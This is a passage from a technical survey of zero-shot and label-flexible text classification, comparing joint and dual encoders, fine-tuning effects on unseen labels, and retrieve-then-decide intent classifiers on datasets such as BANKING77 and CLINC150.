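GLiClass has a much clearer advantage in speed. Stepanov and colleagues measured how many texts per second each model could process on one graphics card, averaged over texts of 64, 256 and 512 tokens:

| Model | 1 label | 8 labels | 32 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiClass, 33 million parameters | 103.8 | 103.5 | 96.8 | 82.6 |
| GLiClass-large | 19.1 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
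| Pair model (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 16.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

With one label, GLiClass-large and the pair model are about equally fast. With 128, GLiClass-large is 70 times faster.

The saving from a joint label encoder is smaller for short texts. The bank's message with all 77 intents makes a sequence of about 360 tokens for GLiClass. A pair model would process about 20 tokens 77 times, or roughly 1,500 in total, which is about four times as many. For a text of 500 tokens, the totals would be about 850 for GLiClass and 39,000 for the pair model.

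The joint approach also slows down eventually, because every token attends to every other, so attention computation grows with (n + m)² for n text tokens and m label tokens. GLiClass accepted inputs of up to about 1,024 tokens, so a list of a thousand labels wouldn't fit. The speed test stopped at 128 labels, before the effect became large.

A later paper from the same company, *The Million-Label NER* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2026), went beyond that point and tested GLiNER with up to 1,024 entity types. GLiNER also puts labels and text into one sequence. The small model's speed fell from 10.7 texts per second with one type to 4.3 with 128 and 0.14 with 1,024. The paper proposes a version with separate encoders for text and labels, so the label vectors can be computed in advance and stored. The smallest model of this version still processed 18.3 texts per second with 1,024 types.

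The separate encoders lost no accuracy. On a benchmark of seven collections, the largest version scored 61.5%, against 60.9% for the largest joint model, and on 19 other collections it averaged 49.7% against 46.4%. The two versions use different pretrained networks and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading. But it shows that joint reading wasn't necessary for a good result, and Stepanov and colleagues conclude that worries about losing the interaction are largely unfounded in this task. They argue that an entity type such as "person" or "chemical compound" means much the same whatever the text. They expect joint encoding may still help when an entity's type depends heavily on the surrounding context.

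### Keeping the text and replacing the labels

In a long conversation, GLiClass has to reread everything whenever a new message arrives or the label list changes. *SCX Router* (Stepanov, Smechov and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with about 600 million parameters, developed by Knowledgator with SCX.ai, that avoids most of this work. Its main task is to pick the language model best suited to a user's request, so its labels are the names of the available models, but it also accepts any other list of labels.

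The saving depends on the order of the input. SCX Router uses a decoder, a transformer in which each token attends only to the tokens before it. The text comes first and the labels follow, so the labels can't affect the computation for the text, and the model can store its results and use them again. For each new message in a conversation, it goes through these steps:

1. It processes only the new tokens and adds their results to the stored ones.
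2. It processes the labels, which attend to the stored text.
3. A small second network of two layers lets the labels attend to each other in both directions.
4. A shared scoring network computes one score per label.
5. It discards the results for the labels and keeps those for the text.

The bank could use this to follow a customer's conversation and add the label mortgage_application halfway through, without processing the earlier messages again. The labels still attend to the whole stored conversation, so scoring them takes more compute as the conversation gets longer.

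As in GLiClass, labels in this design attend to individual words of the text and to each other, but here the words can't attend to the labels. The design doesn't guarantee order invariance either. Stepanov and colleagues shuffled the labels during training to discourage the model from relying on their positions.

They explicitly warn that the model will score any new label name, but the score isn't automatically calibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 70% of predictions scored 0.7 are correct. If the labels are language models, the name of a newly released one gives little information about which requests it handles well, so its score may be far too high or too low compared with those of familiar models. The developer needs results from real requests to check this.

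Even labels seen in training differ in this respect. SCX Router had an average F1 of 0.759 across the eight models in its training data, with a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. It found 95% of the requests that suited Gemma 4 31B, but only 65% of those that suited Qwen3 32B. Stepanov and colleagues therefore recommend a separate threshold for each candidate.

For lists that change often, they suggest instead that the classifier predict stable properties of the request, such as the type of task and its difficulty, while a separate table records how well each language model has done on such requests. Adding a model then means adding a row to the table. They have built this version but report no end-to-end results for it.

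The tests of the released router don't cover new labels, because all eight candidate models were in its training data. On 1,000 tasks, its choices earned an average score of 0.707, compared with 0.696 for always using the single best model. The lead is small, and the tasks came only from benchmarks where the router had shown a gain in at least one comparison.

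## When fine-tuning destroys the ability to predict new labels

A model that reads label descriptions can score a label it never trained on, but the score may be worthless. Chen, Lin and Lin (2025), in *Preserving Zero-shot Capability in Supervised Fine-tuning for Multi-label Text Classification*, tested this on three large collections whose texts carry several labels each:

| Collection | Texts | Labels | Unseen labels | Training texts | Labels per text |
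|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURLEX57K | EU legislation | 4,271 | 163 | 45,000 | 5 |
| MIMIC-III | hospital discharge records | 8,921 | 443 | 47,723 | 15 |
| AmazonCat-13K | product descriptions | 13,330 | 579 | 948,992 | 5 |

Every label has a written description, but no training text has an unseen label. Seen and unseen labels appear in a single ranking, so this is the generalised zero-shot setting.

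Dual encoders, the models of most interest here, do embedding scoring with encoders trained on the task. Chen, Lin and Lin tested two dual encoders. DPR has separate networks for documents and labels, while DEXML uses one network for both. They also trained an ordinary classifier. Let x_i be the vector of document i and z_j the vector of label j's description.

### One measure for all labels and one for the new ones

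With about five correct labels among 4,271, what matters is how near the top the correct ones come. NDCG@5 measures this for the first five positions:

DCG@5 = Σ_r c_r / log2(r + 1), for r from 1 to 5,

where c_r is 1 if the label at position r is correct and 0 otherwise. NDCG@5 is this sum divided by the highest value possible for the document. Suppose a document has five correct labels and the model puts three of them at positions 1, 2 and 4. The sum is 1 + 0.63 + 0.43 = 2.06, the best possible sum is 2.95, and NDCG@5 is 0.70.

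Unseen labels hardly affect this measure because so few documents have them. ZSR@100 is recall within the top 100 for unseen labels only. A random ranking of the 4,271 EURLEX57K labels would score 2.3% (100/4,271).

### High scores overall and zero on new labels

The table shows NDCG (at 5, or at 15 for MIMIC-III) and ZSR@100, both in percent:

| Method | EURLEX57K, all labels | EURLEX57K, unseen | MIMIC-III, all | MIMIC-III, unseen | AmazonCat, all | AmazonCat, unseen |
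|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 29.7 | 38.8 | 8.6 | 26.0 | 5.9 | 26.8 |
| SFR | 6.9 | 18.0 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 79.1 |
| RTS | 22.0 | 48.9 | 10.3 | 21.5 | 12.6 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary classifier | 82.3 | 0 | 52.4 | 0 | 87.0 | 0 |
| DPR | 83.0 | 0 | 56.2 | 0 | 86.9 | 4.6 |
| DEXML | 82.8 | 0 | 55.9 | 0 | 86.6 | 22.0 |

The first three methods use no labelled documents. TF-IDF counts the words that a document and a description share, giving more weight to rare words. SFR is a general embedding model with 7 billion parameters. RTS trains an encoder on the unlabelled documents, for example by matching a title to its text.

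The ordinary classifier was bound to fail on unseen labels, but DPR and DEXML use the label descriptions and still placed none of the correct unseen labels of EURLEX57K in their top 100. Random guessing would do better, so training must have moved these labels down the ranking. Chen, Lin and Lin found that ZSR@100 fell to zero during fine-tuning.

Small differences in the unseen-label results for EURLEX57K mean little, because the test probably contains only 178 cases. All the published figures are multiples of 1/178, and TF-IDF's 38.8% would be 69 cases. A gap of four points is about seven cases, but a fall to zero is far too large to be noise.

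### Why the new labels end up in one place

Chen, Lin and Lin plotted the label vectors in two dimensions and found that, after ordinary fine-tuning, those of the unseen labels had collapsed into a small region away from the others. They attribute this to overfitting on the seen labels, but the way a common training loss is calculated suggests a more specific cause.

Take the dot product s_ij = x_i · z_j as the score and let σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(-s)) turn it into a probability. The loss for a pair is -log σ(s_ij) if label j is correct for document i, and -log(1 - σ(s_ij)) if it is wrong. One training step of size η then changes the label's vector by

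Δz_j = η [ Σ_(i with label j) (1 - σ(s_ij)) x_i - Σ_(i without label j) σ(s_ij) x_i ].

The first sum pulls the label towards the documents that carry it, and the second pushes it away from all the others. For an unseen label the first sum is empty, so each step pushes the label away from every document. Since all unseen labels are pushed away from the same documents, they move in much the same direction.

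In an invented example, documents about fisheries have the vector (1, 1) and documents about road transport have (1, -1). Two unseen labels start at the vectors of the documents they match, "aquaculture" at (1, 1) and "road haulage" at (1, -1). With one document of each kind and η = 1, they move to (-1.68, 0.21) and (-1.68, -0.21) after three steps. The distance between them shrinks from 2 to 0.43, and aquaculture's score for the fisheries document drops from 2 to -1.47.

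This derivation is an interpretation, not a result from the paper, and it simplifies. A real encoder computes all the label vectors from shared weights, so a label can't move on its own. But an experiment in the paper's appendix supports it. Chen, Lin and Lin retrained the models with the unseen labels left out of the training list, so that the loss no longer treated them as wrong answers. These are the ZSR@100 scores:

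| Model | EURLEX57K | MIMIC-III | AmazonCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, unseen labels in the training list | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| DPR, unseen labels left out | 30.9 | 2.5 | 54.1 |
| DEXML, unseen labels in the training list | 0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| DEXML, unseen labels left out | 38.2 | 8.8 | 55.5 |

NDCG@5 on EURLEX57K fell by less than one point in exchange. Most of the damage on EURLEX57K and AmazonCat therefore came from including labels without examples in training. Some weakness remains, since RTS still scores higher on all three collections.

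Suppose the bank adds mortgage_application to its list of intents, has no messages for it yet, and retrains its dual encoder on the full list. Every training message then serves as a negative example for the new intent. The bank would do better to leave the new name out of training and add it only when the classifier runs.

### Collapsed vectors or merely low scores

Low scores alone could also produce the zeros. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, a 2024 paper on image classifiers, reports that fine-tuning on some classes raises their scores above those of absent classes, so the classifier assigns most pictures of absent classes to classes it trained on. Adding a constant γ to every absent class's score corrects many of these errors. Chao and colleagues did the counterpart, subtracting a constant from the scores of seen classes. A developer can estimate γ without examples of the absent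 classes, for instance by treating some training classes as absent and choosing the constant that balances accuracy between those and the rest.

A constant helps only if the model still ranks the unseen labels correctly among themselves. It would help in the invented example, because the fisheries document still scores higher for aquaculture (-1.47) than for road haulage (-1.89), although the gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.42. If the vectors had collapsed completely, all unseen labels would have the same score within any given document, and no constant could separate them.

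The two-dimensional plots can't settle this, since labels that appear close together in them may differ in other dimensions. Ranking the 163 unseen labels of EURLEX57K only against each other would settle it, but Chen, Lin and Lin report only rankings over the full list of labels.

### Freezing the label encoder

Their own remedy is to train only the document side. In OF-DE, a frozen embedding model turns each label description into a vector z_j that training can't change. A learned linear map fits it to the size of the document vector:

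score_ij = cos(x_i, W z_j + b).

W and b are the same for all labels, so training can't move one label without affecting others. Freezing also saves computation, because OF-DE processes the label descriptions only once, while DPR and DEXML process them again at every training step. Chen, Lin and Lin could therefore use SFR, which has 7 billion parameters, for the labels and a small encoder for the documents.

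A second design, OF-LAN, gives each label its own document vector, weighted towards the parts of the document relevant to that label. It computes a query vector for the label, W_attn z_j + b_attn, and uses it to weight the document's word vectors. The small document encoder still runs only once per document, so OF-LAN is a compromise between embedding scoring and a pair model.

They also added an auxiliary task that treats each label description as a short document whose only correct label is itself. In terms of the derivation above, this supplies the missing pull, since an unseen label now has one text that belongs to it. The effect on ZSR@100 was:

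| Model | EURLEX57K | MIMIC-III | AmazonCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OF-DE | 32.6 | 7.6 | 56.4 |
| OF-DE with description training | 44.9 | 9.4 | 58.9 |
| OF-LAN | 38.2 | 12.8 | 31.0 |
| OF-LAN with description training | 43.3 | 16.3 | 64.5 |
| The same, unseen labels left out of training | 50.6 | 19.5 | 65.8 |
| Best method without labelled documents | 48.9 | 26.0 | 79.1 |

Description training raised or lowered NDCG by less than 0.7 points, and both models scored above the best supervised baseline or within about a point of it. Freezing therefore preserves much of the ability to find new labels with almost no loss in performance on seen ones.

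In the main results, which include the unseen labels in training, a method that uses no labelled documents still leads on unseen labels in all three collections: RTS on EURLEX57K, TF-IDF on MIMIC-III and SFR on AmazonCat. When the unseen labels are left out of training, OF-LAN leads on EURLEX57K, but only by about three cases out of 178.

Most users would also read far fewer than the top 100 labels. Within the top ten, OF-LAN with description training found 10.1% of the correct unseen labels on EURLEX57K, none on MIMIC-III and 18.8% on AmazonCat. The best methods that used no labelled documents found 21.9%, 9.4% and 61.9% on the same datasets.

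### A generative model that stops using the list

Generative models can lose the same ability, even though the new labels are in the prompt. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 9,500 synthetic Chinese conversations with an AI assistant. The model had to choose which of ten tools should handle each request, such as image generation or friend recommendations. They then changed the list of tools in three ways. These are accuracies in percent:

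| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten training intents | 22.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Five new intents | 63.0 | 44.5 | 90.6 |
| One intent split into three | 40.2 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Two intents merged into one | 21.6 | 0.0 | 93.6 |

The supervised model kept answering with the ten old names, even when the prompt listed different ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that it had learned to map requests directly to names. Ordinary fine-tuning allows this because a model trained on one fixed list can get every answer right without using the list. Restricting the answers to the options in the prompt would have ruled out the old names, so the two zero scores probably exaggerate how much understanding the model lost.

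Reinforcement learning on the same conversations and the same ten intents had the opposite result. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt, a simple program scored each for format and correctness, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model also wrote a short thought before answering, but this explains little of the gain. Without the thought, accuracy on the three changed lists was 86.4%, 72.7% and 94.4%.

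The difference may arise because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already produces, so it may preserve how the model interprets a prompt. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The comparison was repeated on MultiWOZ, a collection of English conversations about travel, with one of five intents left out of training each time. Accuracy on the missing intent averaged 48% after supervised fine-tuning and 77% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had no advantage on one intent, tourist attractions, where both methods got about 43%.

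### Training on many tasks: FLAN and T0

Supervised fine-tuning can also improve performance on new tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 62 datasets. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and for classification tasks they added the list of possible answers to the prompt.

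Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested FLAN only on clusters it had not trained on. To test entailment, for example, they removed every entailment dataset from training. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when they chose FLAN's best template on development data.

Wei and colleagues ran three further experiments to find the cause. Performance on held-out clusters rose as they increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, except when they added sentiment analysis. Fine-tuning on the same data without the written instructions gave much worse results. Model size mattered most, and the same training improved models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but made models of 8 billion or fewer worse on new tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks uses up a small model's whole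 capacity.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a different result with T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. T0 has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 39 datasets with about eight prompts each. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from tasks it had never trained on, despite being about 16 times smaller. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved on new tasks.

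Sanh and colleagues propose two reasons for the disagreement about size. T0 started from an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole input before it writes and had been trained to fill in missing words, and T0's prompts were more varied. Neither project tested these reasons separately. Eight billion parameters is not a general threshold, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama that Maheshwari and Raina fine-tuned with LoRA also improved on new datasets.

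T0's median score on each of the five held-out datasets also rose when the number of training datasets increased from 39 to 49, and again from 49 to 55. But most of the tests in both projects had only a few possible answers, such as yes, no and maybe. They show that a model can learn to handle new kinds of question, which is a different skill from choosing among dozens of unfamiliar labels.

### Many topic lists

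A closer test for classifiers comes from Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Topical Text Classification with LLMs*. They collected 23 datasets about topics and intents, including BANKING77, legal contracts, medical abstracts and news. They split the datasets into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, with at most 100 training texts per category. These are average macro-F1 scores on the held-out datasets with one correct label per text:

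| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on entailment | 51.1 | 58.6 |
| DeBERTa-large, trained on entailment | 54.4 | 64.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | 64.8 | 67.3 |

The Flan-T5 scores cover 14 of the 18 such datasets because Flan's original training included the other four. Flan-T5's smaller gain is unsurprising, since it had already trained on many tasks. The entailment models' gains are consistent with Laurer and colleagues' experiment on a more varied mix of tasks.

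Gretz and colleagues also checked whether the gains came from familiar subjects. When they kept whole domains out of training, so that a model tested on legal texts had trained on none, DeBERTa's score fell only from 64.0 to 61.8. They then measured how similar each test category's name was to the closest category name in the training data. This similarity had almost no correlation with the model's F1 score (-0.03). For example, "greeting" was a category in two of the datasets, but its F1 was lower than that of other categories even when the name had occurred in training.

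This seems to conflict with SCE's results, where accuracy fell with the share of familiar names. One difference is scale, because SCE trained on only four label sets and Gretz and colleagues' models on 15 or 16. Gretz and colleagues also correlated similarity with F1 after training, not with the improvement from training. A category can have a close match in the training data and still score badly because its texts are hard, so comparing each category's gain with its similarity would be a better test.

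### Training on descriptions instead of texts

A developer who knows the new labels but has no texts for them can still train a model on the labels' meanings. Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023) did this with RoBERTa in *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*. The model classifies a text by filling in a blank, as in "Question: What is the topic of this newsgroup? Answer: ___", using only words that stand for the labels.

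For most topic labels, the training data consisted of the label's name, three related terms, a dictionary definition and the first sentence of the Wikipedia article, so four labels needed only 24 examples. For sentiment, Gao and colleagues used synonyms such as "awful" and short sentences such as "It was terrible."

| Dataset | RoBERTa-large before | After training on its label descriptions |
|---|---|---|
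| AG News (4 topics) | 68.0 | 79.4 |
| Yahoo Answers (10 topics) | 47.7 | 60.8 |
| DBPedia (14 entity categories) | 63.9 | 86.6 |
| Yelp reviews (5 grades) | 38.7 | 51.3 |
| Yelp reviews (positive or negative) | 70.6 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 9 datasets | 58.8 | 77.7 |

The smaller RoBERTa gained 17 points on average and the larger one 19. Results also depended less on the wording of the question. Part of the gain probably comes from training on the same number of examples for every label. Before training, the larger model almost never answered "neutral" on five-grade film reviews.

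The method works even with poor descriptions. In AG News, the label "World" means international news, but neither the dictionary nor Wikipedia describes that meaning under "World". The label's F1 still rose from 61.5 to 81.0.

This training is specific to one label set, so a developer has to repeat it when the labels change. Gao and colleagues tested what carries over by training on descriptions of four newsgroup topics (religion, cars, medicine and guns) and evaluating on the other datasets. RoBERTa-large improved by 4.4 points on AG News, 6.7 on Yahoo Answers and 8.0 on DBPedia, all topic datasets, so it had learned something general about topics. But it lost between 6.6 and 7.2 points on the four datasets of positive and negative reviews. The smaller model gained slightly on those four but not on AG News.

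### What fine-tuning buys on known labels

Developers accept these risks because fine-tuning works so well when the labels stay the same. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, compared small fine-tuned models with prompted ones on six yes-or-no tasks. The prompted models were Qwen2.5-7B for Chinese and Llama-3-8B for English, both 60 to 70 times the size of RoBERTa-base. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that trains on the large model's internal vectors. The table gives accuracies in percent:

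| Task | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Large model, probe | Large model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 88.7 | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| The same, with emoji replacing words | 83.5 | 79.0 | 69.1 |
| The same, with words that sound alike | 81.5 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| Legal text in source code | 96.0 | 92.3 | 80.3 |
| Malicious code | 99.3 | 99.7 | 96.1 |
| False factual statements | 72.7 | 89.3 | 85.7 |

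Fine-tuning taught RoBERTa, the small model, conventions that a prompt didn't convey, such as how people disguise insults. On the three hate-speech tasks, RoBERTa had F1 scores from 82.4 to 88.4, while GPT-4o scored from 74.1 to 79.6 and Qwen scored lower still. But RoBERTa did worse than GPT-4o on statements such as "Beijing is a city in Palau", because recognising these takes knowledge of the world that a few thousand training examples can't supply. Zhang, Huang and colleagues later found the same division across a wider range of tasks.

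The comparison favours the small models because the prompted models are now old and answered without examples, and because Zhang, Huang and colleagues left out fine-tuned large models due to cost. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that a fully fine-tuned Llama3-70B outperformed RoBERTa-large. Fine-tuning, rather than small size, seems to be the main advantage on fixed labels.

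The first drawback of fine-tuning is that it needs labelled data. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset, which for the legal texts is 1,400 examples for two labels. But Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, found that fine-tuning on only ten examples per category beat zero-shot GPT-4 by more than 5% on two tasks and roughly matched it on intents, though it didn't help with sentiment. For the bank, ten examples per intent would mean 770 labelled messages.

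Fine-tuning a model like Llama3-70B takes a lot of computation, while a BERT-sized model needs less. The third drawback is that a fine-tuned model is less flexible. RoBERTa's 96% on legal texts applies to one yes-or-no question. If the definition of legal text changes, the developer has to label and train again, whereas a prompted model needs only a new prompt.

### Does the variety of label sets decide the outcome?

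These results suggest a hypothesis: fine-tuning on one label set teaches a model to recognise those labels, and fine-tuning on many teaches it to use whatever labels it gets. The experiments that measured new labels or tasks both before and after training line up as follows:

| Model and training | Variety in training | Effect on new labels or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised (Feng and colleagues) | 1 label set | 63.0 to 44.5 |
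| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning (Feng and colleagues) | 1 label set | 63.0 to 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, descriptions of four topics (Gao and colleagues) | 1 label set | other topics 59.9 to 66.2, positive or negative reviews 69.0 to 62.2 |
| DeBERTa-large (Gretz and colleagues) | 15 or 16 label sets | 54.4 to 64.0 |
| T0, 3 billion parameters (Sanh and colleagues) | 39 datasets | better |
| FLAN, 8 billion parameters (Wei and colleagues) | about 40 tasks | worse |
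| FLAN, 137 billion parameters (Wei and colleagues) | about 40 tasks | better |

More varied training data helps. The best evidence comes from comparisons within single projects, where adding task clusters to FLAN's training or datasets to T0's improved results on held-out tasks. But variety alone doesn't determine the outcome. The 8-billion-parameter FLAN got worse despite its varied training data. Qwen2.5-7B improved greatly with a single label set when Feng and colleagues changed the training method, and RoBERTa-large improved on new topics after training on four topics.

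The dual encoders DPR and DEXML trained on one label set in every run, so variety in label sets can't explain why their results on new labels ranged from zero to over 50%. The results depended on the collection and on whether the new labels had served as wrong answers in training.

The evidence that variety helps is also incomplete. Adding a dataset to FLAN or T0 adds new texts, instructions and kinds of task along with new labels, and any of these could explain the gain. A cleaner experiment would keep the texts fixed and vary only the label lists. One copy of a model would train on the bank's messages with all 77 intents in every prompt, and a second on the same messages with a different subset of intents each time, some of them reworded. Both would then be tested on intents that neither had trained on. UnLLM's training samples its lists in a similar way, but its open-set tests don't measure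 the ability to predict new labels.

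## Choosing among 77 to 150 similar labels: retrieve first, then decide

A bank that wants to change its intents without retraining has to give the model all 77 of them with every message. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, did this with 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a user's message and the complete list of intents. These are average accuracies on six of their datasets:

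| Dataset | Intents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands (Snips) | 7 | 80.7% |
| Mattress shop | 20 | 37.8% |
| Fantasy cricket app | 53 | 29.9% |
| Voice assistant (MASSIVE) | 60 | 43.2% |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 38.8% |
| General assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 46.8% |

The averages include some very small models, and an answer counted only if it matched the label's name almost exactly. Even so, no model exceeded 80% on BANKING77. The number of labels explains little of the pattern, since the models did better on CLINC150 than on the mattress shop dataset, which has 130 fewer intents. CLINC150's intents cover ten subject areas, while BANKING77's are all about one bank's accounts, cards and payments.

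### What goes wrong as the list grows

One problem with long label lists is that attention weights add up to 1, so every extra label leaves less attention for the others. *From Haystack to Needle* (Vandemoortele, Steenwinckel and colleagues, 2025) cites both this dilution and position bias as reasons why long lists hurt classification, and proposes shortening the list for each text. A large model first labels a few thousand unlabelled texts, choosing from the full list. A small classifier then trains on those answers, using the texts' embeddings, and estimates a probability for every label. The large model classifies each text again, choosing only among the labels with fairly high probabilities and its own previous answer. After several rounds, each text gets its most frequent answer as its label.

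On seven datasets with 11 to 102 classes, this raised macro-F1 by 7.0% on average with Llama-3.1-70B and 3.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the gain may come from voting over several rounds, which would help even if the list stayed the same.

Models can also return labels that are not on the list. According to *TRACER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned seven such labels, including "hotel_launchpad" and "pause_music", when it had to choose among CLINC150's 150 intents.

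Confusion between near-synonymous labels is harder to fix. On the voice-assistant data, Ganesh and colleagues found that the most common error for 21 of the 41 models was to answer "music query" when the right intent was "play music". The models came from many developers, so the labels are probably the cause. Shortening the list doesn't help if both labels stay on it.

Pairwise models avoid long prompts, but they would need 675,000 runs to classify CLINC150's 4,500 test messages, one for each pairing of a message with a label. Embedding scoring takes little compute but often confuses similar labels. A two-step system uses embeddings to cut the list to a few candidates, then a generative model reads those candidates together and chooses one.

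### How SLKR builds and uses its label knowledge

SLKR, the system that Wu and colleagues built, adds a preparation stage in which a strong model writes explanations of the labels. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for this and gave it only the label names and a description of the task, with no customer messages. It writes three things in separate prompts. For the bank, they might look like this (the wording is invented):

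- **A definition of each label.** For top_up_reverted: "The customer's top-up went through, but the money later left the account again."
- **Keywords for each label.** For top_up_reverted: "returned", "reversed", "disappeared", "gone".
- **Boundary rules for pairs that are easy to confuse.** "If the money arrived first, choose top_up_reverted. If it never arrived, choose top_up_failed."

CLINC150's 150 intents form 11,175 pairs, but the strong model writes rules only for the pairs it considers confusable. The results go into a store that doesn't change afterwards. Each message then goes through four steps:

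1. An embedding model with 600 million parameters ranks the labels by the similarity between their definitions and the message. A separate search ranks them by how well their names and keywords match the message's words.
2. The system combines the two rankings and keeps the top 15 labels.
3. It collects the rules whose two labels are both among those 15, ranks the rules against the message in the same two ways, and keeps up to five.
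4. A small generative model reads the message, the 15 names and definitions and the chosen rules, and picks a label.

Step 2 can't simply add the scores, because cosine similarities and keyword scores are on different scales. It uses reciprocal-rank fusion, which looks only at positions:

q_i = 1 / (c + r_i) + λ / (c + s_i),

where r_i is label i's position in the ranking by definition and s_i its position in the ranking by keywords. The constant λ sets how much the keywords count. A larger c narrows the difference between neighbouring positions, so a first place in one ranking counts for less. With c = 60, λ = 1 and invented positions, the bank's message about the vanished top-up might give:

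| Label | Position by definition | Position by keywords | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| top_up_failed | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 |
| pending_top_up | 2 | 3 | 0.0320 |
| top_up_reverted | 17 | 2 | 0.0291 |
| lost_or_stolen_card | 12 | 40 | 0.0239 |
| card_arrival | 15 | 55 | 0.0220 |

With definitions alone, a shortlist of 15 would have left out the right label and kept the two card intents. The fused ranking puts the right label ahead of both, though still behind top_up_failed. That order doesn't matter as long as the right label makes the shortlist, because the small model makes the final choice.

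### The right label is usually on the shortlist but often not near the top

Wu and colleagues measured how often the right label was among the first 3, 5, 10 and 15 after fusion. Besides BANKING77 and CLINC150, they used abstracts of scientific papers and a collection of 719 books in several languages:

| Dataset | Labels | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 77 | 74.7% | 83.5% | 94.3% | 97.2% |
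| CLINC150 | 150 | 86.2% | 92.4% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Research areas | 143 | 79.5% | 87.8% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| Books by discipline | 38 | 73.7% | 81.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% |

On BANKING77, a system that answered with its first-ranked label would be right at most 74.7% of the time. The shortlist of 15 labels omits the correct one for only 87 of the 3,080 test messages. Similarity is therefore good at narrowing down the labels but much worse at choosing among those that remain. These rankings also used keywords, so embeddings alone might do worse.

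A larger embedding model may choose labels better than SLKR's small generative model, Qwen3.5-4B. In Aarab's benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 on BANKING77 without a shortlist or second model, while Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.67 in SLKR when it chose from all 77 names. Wu and colleagues didn't test embedding scoring on its own, so their results don't show how much the generative model adds to a strong embedding model.

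### Where the accuracy comes from

They tested two small generative models as the final decision-maker. The table shows accuracy on BANKING77, with the average length of the input across the three public datasets:

| What the small model reads | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All label names | 68.8% | 61.2% | 900 |
| All names with definitions | 73.0% | 65.9% | 2,700 |
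| One labelled example per label | 74.8% | 71.6% | 4,700 |
| Labelled examples similar to the message | 75.3% | 70.3% | 1,200 |
| 15 retrieved names with definitions | 77.1% | 67.8% | 1,000 |
| The same with up to five rules (SLKR) | 77.5% | 73.4% | 1,400 |

With Qwen3.5-4B, definitions added 4.2 points and the shortlist added 4.1. The rules added 0.4, about 12 of the 3,080 messages. The split between definitions and shortlist is approximate. Wu and colleagues named the second row after Kumar and colleagues' GEN-Z, so besides adding definitions, it may change how the model scores labels.

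A further test supports the estimate that the rules add little for this model on BANKING77. Five eligible rules picked at random gave 76.7%, slightly below the 77.1% without any rules. Including every eligible rule gave 77.5%, the same as the five most relevant, but used about seven times as many tokens for rules. Choosing relevant rules therefore saves tokens and avoids the small loss from picking them at random.

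The rules helped the weaker model, Ministral-3-3B, much more, adding nearly six points, which was more than the definitions or the shortlist added. Perhaps Qwen3.5-4B can already tell from two definitions how the labels differ, while the smaller model needs the difference spelled out. The test with random rules used Qwen3.5-4B, so it doesn't show whether Ministral needed relevant rules or would have gained from any rules.

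SLKR was the best of the six methods on all four datasets with Qwen3.5-4B. With Ministral, it was best on all but CLINC150, where showing the model similar labelled examples worked slightly better. On the books dataset, using all the rules was clearly worse than selecting five, but the test set has only 179 books.

Accuracy on BANKING77 is still far below the 97.2% maximum possible with the 15-label shortlist. When the shortlist included the right label, Qwen3.5-4B chose it about 80% of the time. Retrieval accounts for fewer than three of the 22.5 percentage points lost.

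GPT-5.6 Sol got 86.0% when it classified the messages directly. It also wrote the small model's definitions, which suggests that much of the gap between them comes from how well they apply those definitions. But even a strong model has trouble with the full set of intents. *RuleChef* (2026) reports that the large open model Kimi-K2 got over 98% on 200 BANKING77 messages from just 25 intents. That test is much easier because it leaves out many of the most similar intents.

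Classifiers trained on the bank's labelled messages do better than any of these systems. *DeepOpen* (2026) reports 94.1% on BANKING77 and 98.0% on CLINC150. For BANKING77 it started from Laya, a model that can score any list of options, and replaced the scoring with a head for the fixed list, so the resulting classifier can't accept a 78th intent. Part of its advantage may come from learning how the annotators used the labels, including their mistakes, which no definition written from the names alone can convey.

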